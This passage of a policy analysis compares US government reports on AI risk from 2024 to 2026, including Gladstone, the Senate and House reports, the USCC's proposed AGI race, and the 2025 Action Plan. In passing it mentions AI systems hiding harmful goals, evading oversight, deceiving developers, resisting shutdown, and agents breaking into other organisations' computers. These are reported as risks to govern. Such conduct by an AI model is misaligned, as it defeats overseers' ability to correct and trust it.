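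The interviewees may still have been right despite these weaknesses. Employees who criticize their employer usually want to stay anonymous, and no outsider had the power to inspect the companies. The interviews therefore support the observatory and the interim reporting better than they support a ban, which needs evidence about what the models can do.

Gladstone made its money by briefing officials, so it had an interest in its own recommendation that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, the third author, had left the company by the time the plan came out. On the day of publication he launched a political action committee to campaign for AI safety laws.

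Other experts were divided. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the computer scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" in the plan along with many real threats. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without some shock. He also questioned the proposal to outlaw the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms, because open-source developers might move to Europe. Edouard Harris called the proposal "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" but defended it, arguing that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and that nobody can take the model back.

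According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone gave three replies to the competition framing: the rules would affect only a few companies, some loss of speed is unavoidable if AI is to be safe, and better security would help the United States compete, since anyone who stole a model would gain the American lead. The third is the strongest because even someone who cares only about beating China should accept it. But it justifies only guarding models, not limiting how powerful they can be. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of why China would sign a treaty alongside a system of supply controls run by the United States and its allies.

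The State Department did not comment, and the plan's first page says that it does not represent the government's views.

### The Senate roadmap

Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts between September and December 2023. MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost* notes that the meetings were private and that only the four hosts could ask questions. Guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the leaders of the AFL-CIO and of a large civil rights coalition. Eric Schmidt and Yll Bajraktari, who had run the National Security Commission on AI, also attended.

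The commission influenced the first recommendation of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap*, published on May 15, 2024. The senators wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI, the figure the commission had proposed, "as soon as possible". Schumer said a similar amount could go to defense, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). The senators did not adopt the commission's proposals for mandatory risk assessments or a task force on civil liberties.

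In most of the other recommendations, the senators asked committees to "consider" or "explore" something. On discrimination, they wrote that existing civil rights laws must apply to AI and that committees should look for gaps, but they acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". They were firmer about privacy and supported a comprehensive federal law. They also suggested legislation to ban social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior, and contrasted American freedom with the practice of the Chinese Communist Party. China could therefore be a reason to protect rights as well as to hurry, though it did not seem to be a reason to act on biased hiring or policing, where the offender would be American.

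The introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", but the roadmap never uses the phrase "loss of control". It deals with AGI in the chapter on national security. The senators asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it could do, and then develop a policy. They also wanted intelligence agencies to keep watching adversaries' work on AGI. They proposed a test for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as it does with nuclear weapons information.

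It was reasonable to ask for a definition of AGI, since experts disagreed about what it is and when it might arrive. But the senators did not wait for agreement on the benefits of AI before naming a sum of money. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and said that any system of rules should allow "continued AI innovation". In the chapter on transparency, they wrote more explicitly that new requirements should not inhibit innovation.

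### The shadow report

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses to the roadmap, which software companies praised and civil rights groups mostly condemned. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought compromise had stripped the document of protections for rights. Cody Venzke of the ACLU pointed out that the senators wanted more money for AI in defense and intelligence but proposed almost no binding safeguards for watchlists, border searches or lethal force. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, was milder and called the roadmap "a first small step".

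On May 20, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates released a rival document arguing that the forums had delayed legislation while giving companies privileged access. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024), a copy of this shadow report, says that 41 percent of forum participants had ties to the technology industry. That figure supports the complaint less than the report suggests, because the other 59 percent came from elsewhere. Better evidence is that the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of police technology, and the one on national security included no critics of how the government uses technology to police migrants.

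The shadow report cites 206 sources on 11 subjects, from racial justice and immigration to climate change, but loss of control is not one of them. Both it and Gladstone's report expressed distrust of the companies, called for enforceable rules and said Congress was moving too slowly, yet they had almost no dangers in common. Gladstone had responded to the criticism that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms by saying the government should deal with both, but its own plan addressed catastrophic risk, while the shadow report's addressed present harms.

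The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, responded differently to the roadmap. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 2024) treated the roadmap as a basis for legislation and proposed ways to carry it out. This may have been tactical, since the senators had at least asked about AGI and testing before release, which gave a group worried about those subjects something to build on.

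### The Homeland Security board

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the secretary of homeland security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named more than 20 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and NVIDIA, whose companies built most of the leading models and the chips they relied on. Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman represented companies that might use AI in essential services or defense. Other members included Wiley and several other civil rights advocates, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

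In November the department and the board published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. It assigns tasks to cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and public agencies, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*. This division has a practical advantage over a general call for safety, because a water company whose AI system fails cannot blame the developer for a missed check that the framework assigns to the company.

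The framework covers three kinds of failure, according to Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure*: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and mistakes in design or implementation. The first two are misuse. At a water plant where AI controls the chlorine, a criminal might use AI to break into the network, or feed the controller false sensor readings so that it adds too much chlorine. The third kind is an accident, which could happen at the same plant if the controller got the dose wrong because its developers had not trained it on floodwater.

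The framework has no separate category for loss of control, so a controller that resisted its operators would have to count as a design mistake, which suggests something engineers can find and fix. But the framework recommended that developers evaluate dangerous capabilities and align their models with human values, so the board had not ignored the problem entirely. It also recommended testing for bias. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes the framework as building on the AI Bill of Rights and Biden's order.

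Because all of these tasks were voluntary, nobody had to decide what happens when a safety test delays a product, which helps explain why the board's executives and civil rights advocates could both accept the result. *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure* (Silva, 2024) mentioned concerns that the framework might change. The board ended two months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new administration, when Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees and Trump revoked the order that had created the board. Companies could still follow the framework, but the board was no longer there to keep it up to date.

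### The House task force

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024 and each appointed 12 members. Its mandate put US leadership in AI ahead of guardrails. Members were to explore how the country could continue to "lead the world in AI innovation" while considering appropriate guardrails, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, chaired the group and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was co-chair.

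The bipartisan House task force's report of December 17 runs to 273 pages (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). It has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). Government use of AI comes first, followed by federal preemption of state law (whether Congress should override the states' AI rules) and data privacy. National security is fourth and civil rights sixth. Later chapters cover subjects such as small business, farming and health care. No chapter is about AGI, loss of control or catastrophic risk. The chapter order is weak evidence of the members' priorities. Education comes seventh, just after civil rights, but few people would infer that the members considered it less important. The guiding principles are better evidence.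 Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists promoting innovation just before protecting people from harm.

The civil rights chapter was stronger than the equivalent passage in the Senate roadmap. The members wrote that discrimination can come from a system's design, its training data or the people who use it. The ACLU welcomed their particular attention to police face recognition. They wanted people to stay involved in highly consequential decisions and agencies to guard against discriminatory uses. Wiley responded more warmly than she had in May. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), she credited the members with recognizing a "critical need for guardrails".

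The members were concerned that adversaries were adopting AI for military use, and they recommended continued oversight of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. They disagreed with Gladstone about open-weight models, finding little evidence to justify restricting them. They recommended that Congress concentrate on demonstrable harms and keep monitoring the risks, including whether AI makes chemical or biological weapons easier to build. Waiting for demonstrable harm suits a hiring tool, which a company can withdraw, much better than an open-weight model, which can't be recalled once released, as Edouard Harris pointed out.

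The task force preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. It favored light regulation and considered it unreasonable to expect Congress to act on everything at once, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Under this approach, a bank regulator can check a lending model, but no existing regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that its developer could not stop. The members admitted that "many issues of significant relevance to AI were not fully explored", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024).

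### The five signs compared

| Sign | Gladstone plan | Senate roadmap | Homeland Security framework | House report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Help decide whether to monitor AI as a weapons risk | Chosen by the senators: guide committees | Protect critical infrastructure | Keep the US lead and consider guardrails |
| What comes first | Weaponization, then loss of control | Research funding | Attacks that use AI | Government use of AI |
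| Most concrete advice | Licensing agency, limits on computation | $32 billion a year | Voluntary tasks for five groups | Oversight through existing regulators |
| Where the danger sits | US companies and those who steal from them | Adversaries, and some US systems | Attackers and operators' own systems | Adversaries and US systems |
| What yields in a conflict | Speed and open models | Rules that would inhibit innovation | Not settled | Broad or early regulation |
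| Likely ranking | Misuse and loss of control, then accidents | Competition, misuse, rights harm, accidents | Misuse, accidents, rights harm | Competition, then misuse and rights harm |

The Senate ranking is the easiest to dispute, because someone who gives more weight to the privacy law than to the weapons proposals could put rights harm second. Competition's place at the top is more secure, since the spending target and the way the senators handled conflicts both support it. In the House report, misuse and rights harm are too close to rank one above the other.

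The offices' mandates predict the reports' rankings of risks fairly well. A nonproliferation office received a report about weapons, and a department that protects infrastructure received one about attacks and breakdowns. The bureau's mandate doesn't explain Gladstone's emphasis on loss of control, because the bureau usually deals with weapons that people choose to use. Gladstone's team had been warning officials about advanced AI before the contract existed, so the bureau could largely predict their opinion when it hired them.

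### Loss of control as a security problem

Gladstone's history is the best evidence that framing loss of control as a security problem can win it attention. The government had no office for runaway AI, but an office for weapons of mass destruction paid for the plan. Mowshowitz thought that most national security officials could respond only to specific, tangible scenarios, often involving a foreign enemy, so anyone who wanted their help would have to start with such a scenario.

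Gladstone's framing won a State Department contract and some headlines, but there is little sign that it persuaded lawmakers in 2024. The Senate had held its forum on AI risks before Gladstone delivered the plan, and the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war in May 2023. Neither the senators nor the House members adopted Gladstone's language, and they put AGI under national security or left it out of their chapters.

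Others still warned about losing control of AI. In March 2025, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek 2025), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, urged Trump to ensure that his office did not lose its power to "an out-of-control AI" or a rival. *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the research group METR, warned that AI systems could plausibly develop harmful goals and hide them, and listed this risk beside cyberattacks and weapons. By January 2026 Lieu was attending a meeting on AGI that covered misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and potential loss of control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also lists loss of control with cyber and weapons threats.

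Proposals for government control also returned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which Anthropic proposed in June 2026. This is closer to the licensing agency Gladstone proposed than most observers would have predicted in 2024. But by 2026 models had improved a great deal, and researchers had more evidence of systems evading oversight. Those changes explain the renewed interest at least as well as the choice of words does.

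The security framing also defined the danger in terms of an adversary, which made keeping AI away from that adversary the obvious remedy. The Senate's classification test is based on what would happen if an adversary acquired a system, so a model that deceives its own developers could easily pass it. Better laboratory security would prevent theft of the model but would not show the staff whether it is safe to use.

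Fear of a rival can support building AGI faster instead of slowing it down. Gladstone argued that AGI was dangerous enough for the government to slow its development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also regarded AGI as a matter of national security, proposed a government-backed program to build it first. Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them depends on whether the builder can control AGI. People who see a rival as the only danger overlook that question.

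Mowshowitz also pointed out that Gladstone's plan itself tied loss of control to alignment failure, which left out the possibility that people might hand over control willingly. A company whose rivals make faster decisions by leaving them to AI may feel forced to do the same, even if every system does what its owner wants. A security agency would then have no theft or malfunction to detect.

The move toward security also weakens the protection of rights. Venzke criticized the Senate roadmap on the grounds that security agencies already have broad exemptions from civil rights safeguards. Outsiders also find it harder to examine a danger once it is assigned to those agencies. Classifying a powerful model might keep an adversary from copying it, but it would also prevent most independent researchers from finding its faults.

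Mowshowitz considered the compromise worthwhile, because threats from human enemies are real and justify many of the same measures. He is right about guarding model weights and about some kinds of testing, including the federal evaluations for national security risks that the White House endorsed in 2025 and that Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. But testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not show whether the model will accept a shutdown command. Officials have to request a shutdown test separately, and a list of foreign threats gives them little reason to do so.

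## The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 to 2026

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in November 2024 but left the proposal out of its public recommendations the following year. By 2026 it was more worried about Chinese AI models running inside American organizations and about who buys Americans' personal data.

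### The commission's assignment

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it approved permanent normal trade relations with China. Commissioner Mike Kuiken recalled in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers wanted someone to keep watch on both China and the executive branch afterward. The commission's task is to report on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship". Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members. It usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report of about 800 pages.

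Kuiken said Congress has to deal with the "alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks for the ones farther off. His fellow commissioner Leland Miller added that the staff push back when the evidence does not support what a commissioner wants to write.

The commission's assignment, like those of the civil rights bodies, largely determines which risks it puts first, so its silence about biased police software in the United States is very weak evidence of how its members judge that risk. Its treatment of AGI is a better test of their judgment, because an American system that nobody can control would also threaten national security.

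### The Manhattan Project proposal

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted for it. They named ten as the most important, the first of which was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commission proposed that Congress authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund those contracts. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders. A chip factory has to fill DX-rated orders before those from its ordinary customers and most military programs. The commission did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program.

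The commission's definition of AGI was also unclear. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people. Congress could not use this definition to tell when the program had succeeded. The difference also matters for safety, because people would probably find it much harder to check the work of a system that outperforms every expert than the work of one that only matches them.

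The recommendation doesn't mention safety. It includes no tests that a system must pass, no money for research on control and no condition under which the program would pause. The comparison with the atomic bomb may have made this easier to overlook. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, so the builders of the first one did not have to consider whether it would act against their instructions. Even so, they calculated beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

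Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave Reuters the clearest explanation of the proposal. "China is racing towards AGI", he said, arguing that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government and might have gained from a large federal program. He and Michael Wessel had co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, where an analyst from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, testified about China's AI industry.

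### Was China racing to AGI?

The commission drew on that hearing for the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI. In 2017, two months after a Google program beat China's best player at the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to lead in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. One estimate put state-led investment in the chip industry at more than $150 billion since 2014. The chapter also describes Chinese work on military uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and speeding up decisions.

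None of this is evidence of a project to build AGI. The commission itself found that the United States led in most of the ingredients, including advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Huawei advertised a chip with up to 80 percent of the performance of an older NVIDIA model, but outside analysts found that the chip's improvement over its predecessor was smaller than Huawei had claimed.

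Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the commission's 793-page report, points out that the report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend racing to build it. China's 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for its AI industry in 2030. That was only slightly above what market forecasters expected, and below their forecast for the United States, so it looks like an ordinary industrial goal. Chinese leaders had also begun to talk about the dangers of AI. In July 2024 the Communist Party published a document that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

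Obsolete also lists technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and to OpenAI as "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes make it harder to assume that the commission had better evidence than it published, though they do not show that it was wrong about China.

The other main objection is that the proposal could start the race it was meant to win. The critique compares this risk to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. The warnings helped justify a large buildup before new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented that if the United States reached AGI a year before anyone else, China would know that AGI was possible, have some idea how to build it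 and have every reason to hurry. Gwern could not see what purpose the lead would serve unless the United States was prepared to sabotage or attack Chinese laboratories during that year.

Helberg did not reply to the newsletter's request for comment, but the commission could have answered in several ways. China might keep a program secret, and the chapter mentions a precedent, Project 596, which produced a Chinese atomic bomb in 1964. China's ability to build AGI may also matter more than its official intentions. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the leading American models despite export controls. DeepSeek describes AGI as its own goal. Finally, if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, even a small chance of a Chinese program would be worth guarding against.

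These answers make a good case for watching China closely and protecting American laboratories from theft, but a weaker one for a public crash program. Training the largest models takes enormous data centers, which are much harder to hide than a plan, and American companies were spending far more than Chinese ones. The commission's own staff reported in a 2026 paper that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. So China was probably not running a crash program when the commission proposed one. It is harder to know whether an American program would have provoked one, but the commission did not discuss that possibility in its recommendation. The insurance argument also assumes that whoever wins the race can control what they have built.

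### Quantum computers, chips and drones in 2025

The commission made 28 recommendations in November 2025. The public ones do not mention AGI, although a proposal about AGI had led the list a year earlier. The eighth recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex and may mention AGI.

Turnover may partly explain this, as four of the 12 members, including Helberg and Wessel, left between the two reports. The subjects also changed. According to USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), that year's hearings dealt with manufacturing, space, energy, supply chains and China's foreign relations, and members visited companies and universities in southern California to learn about quantum technology. The members barely mentioned AI in their introduction, grouping it with quantum computing as a technology that could speed up China's military and intelligence work.

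In 2025, the commission described quantum computing in the kind of language it had used for AGI in 2024. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects bank transfers and government messages. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a national goal named "Quantum First" by 2030. In it, the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build such a machine and is probably hiding its most advanced work.

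The commission was more candid than Helberg was about AGI, because it labeled its assumption as an assumption. That assumption is almost impossible to disprove, since successful hiding would leave no evidence. But a mistake would do less damage here, because the commission wanted some of the money to go to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which would protect Americans whether or not China is racing. The AGI proposal included nothing that would be similarly useful if its premise were false.

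On AI itself, the commission wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in the most advanced chips, so that officials could find those that smugglers had diverted to China. It also wanted to move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use chips above a certain power only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to know who these customers were and report suspicious activity. Access to rented chips can be cut off overnight, which isn't possible once a country owns them. The commission also wanted a fixed policy of denying licenses for items that officials already normally refused to license for China.

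Miller told ChinaTalk he thought the existing system was set up to fail because the commerce secretary has to promote American businesses abroad, which discourages strict controls on what they may sell. The commission therefore wanted a single agency for export controls and sanctions, with security as its main job.

The commission was less strict about safety when the United States was building the technology. It recommended a government-owned factory to produce drones, some of them lethal, that the military could field within 12 to 24 months. The factory would improve them after deployment instead of "deferring capability in pursuit of flawless specifications". In another recommendation, the commission told the Pentagon to deploy autonomous systems rapidly, including in combat, and told other agencies to approve self-driving vehicles and medical robots faster. It also asked the State Department,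 in the same recommendation, to lead work with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons. Apart from that item, the commission accepted accidents with American machines as a result of moving fast. The National Security Commission on AI had also wanted speed, but it had at least asked for new kinds of testing.

### Chinese models inside American organizations

In March 2026 the commission published *Two Loops*, a staff paper in which Ngor Luong argued that China was trying to lead through widespread use of AI rather than counting on a single breakthrough (Luong, 2026). Luong had testified to the commission in 2024 as a CSET analyst and later joined its staff.

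The first of Luong's two loops is digital. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge little for access, so developers around the world adopt the models and improve them, which attracts more users. By the time of the paper, the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite score at a quarter of the price. The second loop is physical. Factories and robots that run on AI produce data that nobody can copy from the internet, and companies use these data to improve the next models. American export controls slow the first loop by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can train on, but Luong found them poorly suited to slowing the second.

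Luong also noted that in official documents, the Chinese phrase often translated as "AGI" refers to broadly capable AI that can raise productivity in particular industries, whether or not it matches human intelligence. This weakens the case for the 2024 proposal, but she left open whether China had chosen its approach or had settled for it because it lacked chips. If it had settled, more chips might lead it to pursue AGI, which would be an argument for export controls but not for a race.

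A commission delegation led by Kuiken went to China in July 2026, the first such visit in seven years, but could not get many of the meetings it asked for. This account comes from 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an unfriendly Chinese retelling of a Reuters story. In it, the analyst Denis Simon explains that China regards the commission as a participant in policy, so letting technology executives speak openly to its members would be risky and bring little benefit. This lack of access makes it harder for the commission to judge what Chinese laboratories intend. In August the commission turned to data, warning that China was collecting business and factory data that American companies could not reach. Kuiken said its most important recommendation was for a national data strategy, including a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset.

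Data and AI each got a chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which came out on November 18. The commission now made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes three that concern AI or the data behind it:

- Anyone who wants to use a Chinese open-weight model in critical infrastructure, in national security or with sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a permit that expires. Companies would also have to disclose more about where their models come from.
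- Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. This covers advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins chips together.
- Data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, would need a consumer's consent before selling or sharing it. They could not send sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent.

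The first proposal is the closest the commission came to a safety rule for AI models. The commissioners were concerned about cybersecurity and data leaks, which are mainly misuse risks. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not automatically send anything to China, but the model could still contain hidden behavior or write insecure code. Only a good assessment would find these problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned two days later that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

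Under the proposal, whether a model needs an assessment also depends on where it comes from. An American model that gives dangerous medical advice in the same hospital would not need one, although the patient would be no better off. Defenders could reply that the Chinese government can pressure Chinese developers in ways that have no American equivalent. That is a good reason to check Chinese models first, but it does not justify leaving the others unchecked.

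### Whom the consent rule protects

The rule on data brokers came from the commission's chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition", though the White House might have put a similar rule in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The two halves of the proposal would protect different people from different threats. The consent requirement would apply to sales within the United States, so it would protect consumers from American brokers and their customers. For example, a woman whose phone records her visits to a clinic could stop a broker from selling that record to an advertiser or an insurer. This is an ordinary rights protection that would help her regardless of any threat from China.

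The ban on transfers to adversaries protects the state more than the individual. The commission would apply it even when a person had agreed to the sale, so national security would override her consent. The ban would also change less than the domestic half of the proposal, because a 2024 law already forbids brokers to transfer Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries.

So rivalry with China led the commission to propose a real protection for Americans, firmer than what the National Security Commission had proposed for private companies. But the protection's origin in that rivalry also limits it. The Blueprint called for companies to collect only the data they need, whereas a consent rule lets them collect as much as people agree to, and most people click "agree" without reading. The commission also wanted the government to recognize data as an asset, which gives agencies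 and companies a reason to gather more of it. As Radio Free Asia describes the proposal, it would not help a person whom an American agency misidentifies or watches unlawfully.

### What changed in three years

The commission's mandate, the first of the five signs, was the same in all three years and so cannot explain the differences among its reports, but the other four signs changed.

| Sign | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
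|---|---|---|---|
| Order and space | AGI leads the ten key recommendations | Export controls open the numbered list; AI has no chapter of its own | Data and AI fill chapters 7 and 8 of 10 |
| Most concrete advice on AI | Multiyear contracts and top priority with suppliers | Chip tracking; a plan for autonomous systems in 180 days | Security assessments, exporters' certificates, consumers' consent |
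| Where the danger sits | China reaching AGI first | China's factories and chip smugglers | Chinese models and buyers, and some American brokers |
| What yields in a conflict | Other customers' orders | Chip sales, and perfection in American weapons | Chip sales, cheap models and brokers' profits |
| Likely ranking | Competition, then misuse | Competition, then misuse | Competition, misuse, then rights harm |

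The order of topics is the weakest evidence here of which risks the Commission put first. The numbered list in 2025 follows chapter order, so export controls come first partly because the chapter on Russia, Iran and North Korea came early.

The commission put competition first throughout, but what it meant by competition changed. In 2024 it wanted the government to win a race to a single invention. In 2025 it was mainly trying to keep chips from China and to build drones faster than before. By 2026 many Americans liked the Chinese product, and the commission had to deal with that too. Being first would not solve that problem, and two of the three proposals in 2026 are ordinary regulation, with assessments, permits and consent forms.

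The commission thus became more willing to restrict American companies, at least in deals with China. Its treatment of loss of control changed much less. In 2024 it proposed building the most powerful AI possible but did not say how anyone would control it. None of the 2025 or 2026 AI recommendations described above deals with a system that resists its operators, though agents had become much more capable by then.

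### The Genesis Mission and other results

Congress did not create an AGI program. The closest thing to one was President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, issued six days after the commission's 2025 report. It described a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Trump's order resembles the commission's proposed "Manhattan Project" for AGI mostly in name. It told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, and to use that platform to train AI models and agents that would speed up research. The department had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The order does not set AGI as a goal.

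This makes the Genesis Mission more modest and clearer than the commission's plan. Officials can check whether a platform has helped design a better battery material, but the commission never explained how to recognize AGI. The order relies on existing funds and whatever Congress later provides, and it does not give AI companies priority access to the country's chips and equipment. It also creates less danger of losing control of AI, because its models are tools for particular scientific problems. Some danger remains, since the order envisages agents that help run experiments, and a model that is good at biology can help someone make a pathogen.

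There is little reason to credit the commission with the order. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling AI a second Manhattan Project since early 2025, and the comparison was common in Washington, perhaps partly because of the commission. But carrying out the 2024 proposal would have meant paying companies to build AGI, which Trump did not need to do because they were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars of their own money.

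The commission has had more success with narrower advice. It points out that Congress adopted many of its 2017 proposals on foreign investment in a law the following year. Its record on chips is mixed. In 2025 it asked for a policy of always denying export licenses that officials had only presumed they would deny. But the government kept licensing some sales. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of its older Hopper chips to China in the third quarter of 2026. The company said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

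The 2026 report attributes most of China's "substantial" gap in computing power to export controls. This is plausible, though the commission had recommended tighter controls and so had an interest in finding that they worked. The commission also found that Chinese companies were using NVIDIA chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules against this in the same week, too soon for the report to have prompted them, but the commission had asked for supervised cloud access a year earlier.

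## The White House from the 2025 Action Plan to the 2026 superintelligence task force

In July 2025 the White House published its Action Plan for winning the AI race, which treated unpredictable models mainly as a research problem. Fifteen months later, a White House task force asked the president's science advisers to assess "model control and accountability" as one of three areas of AI risk. Donald Trump was still president and still wanted American dominance in AI without new rules for developers, but by then AI agents from several American companies had broken into other organizations' computers.

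### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* was written by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies. Its aims included removing regulations that slowed developers, speeding up permits for data centers and getting allies to buy American AI instead of Chinese. Trump wrote in the introduction that breakthroughs in AI could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

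The 2025 Action Plan addressed misuse more concretely than other dangers. AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so the plan called for every institution with federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and check their customers. Suppliers would also share information about suspicious buyers, because someone turned away by one company can try another. To counter cyberattacks, the plan proposed a center where operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings about AI-related threats. It also called for federal experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

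A shorter passage in the Action Plan covers unpredictable models. It says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI where lives are at stake. The plan proposes a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how models reach their outputs, how people can control AI systems and how to make those systems resist attack. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI had made much the same argument about adoption. Research on control could help prevent loss of control as well as accidents, but the plan gives the program no budget or deadline. Its stated concern is that a system may be too unreliable to use, not that it may resist its operators.

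Harm to rights got less attention than it had under Biden. The 2025 Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The effect on civil rights may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework's language on diversity mostly concerned who should sit on the teams that assess risks. NIST could delete that language and keep its separate advice on harmful bias.

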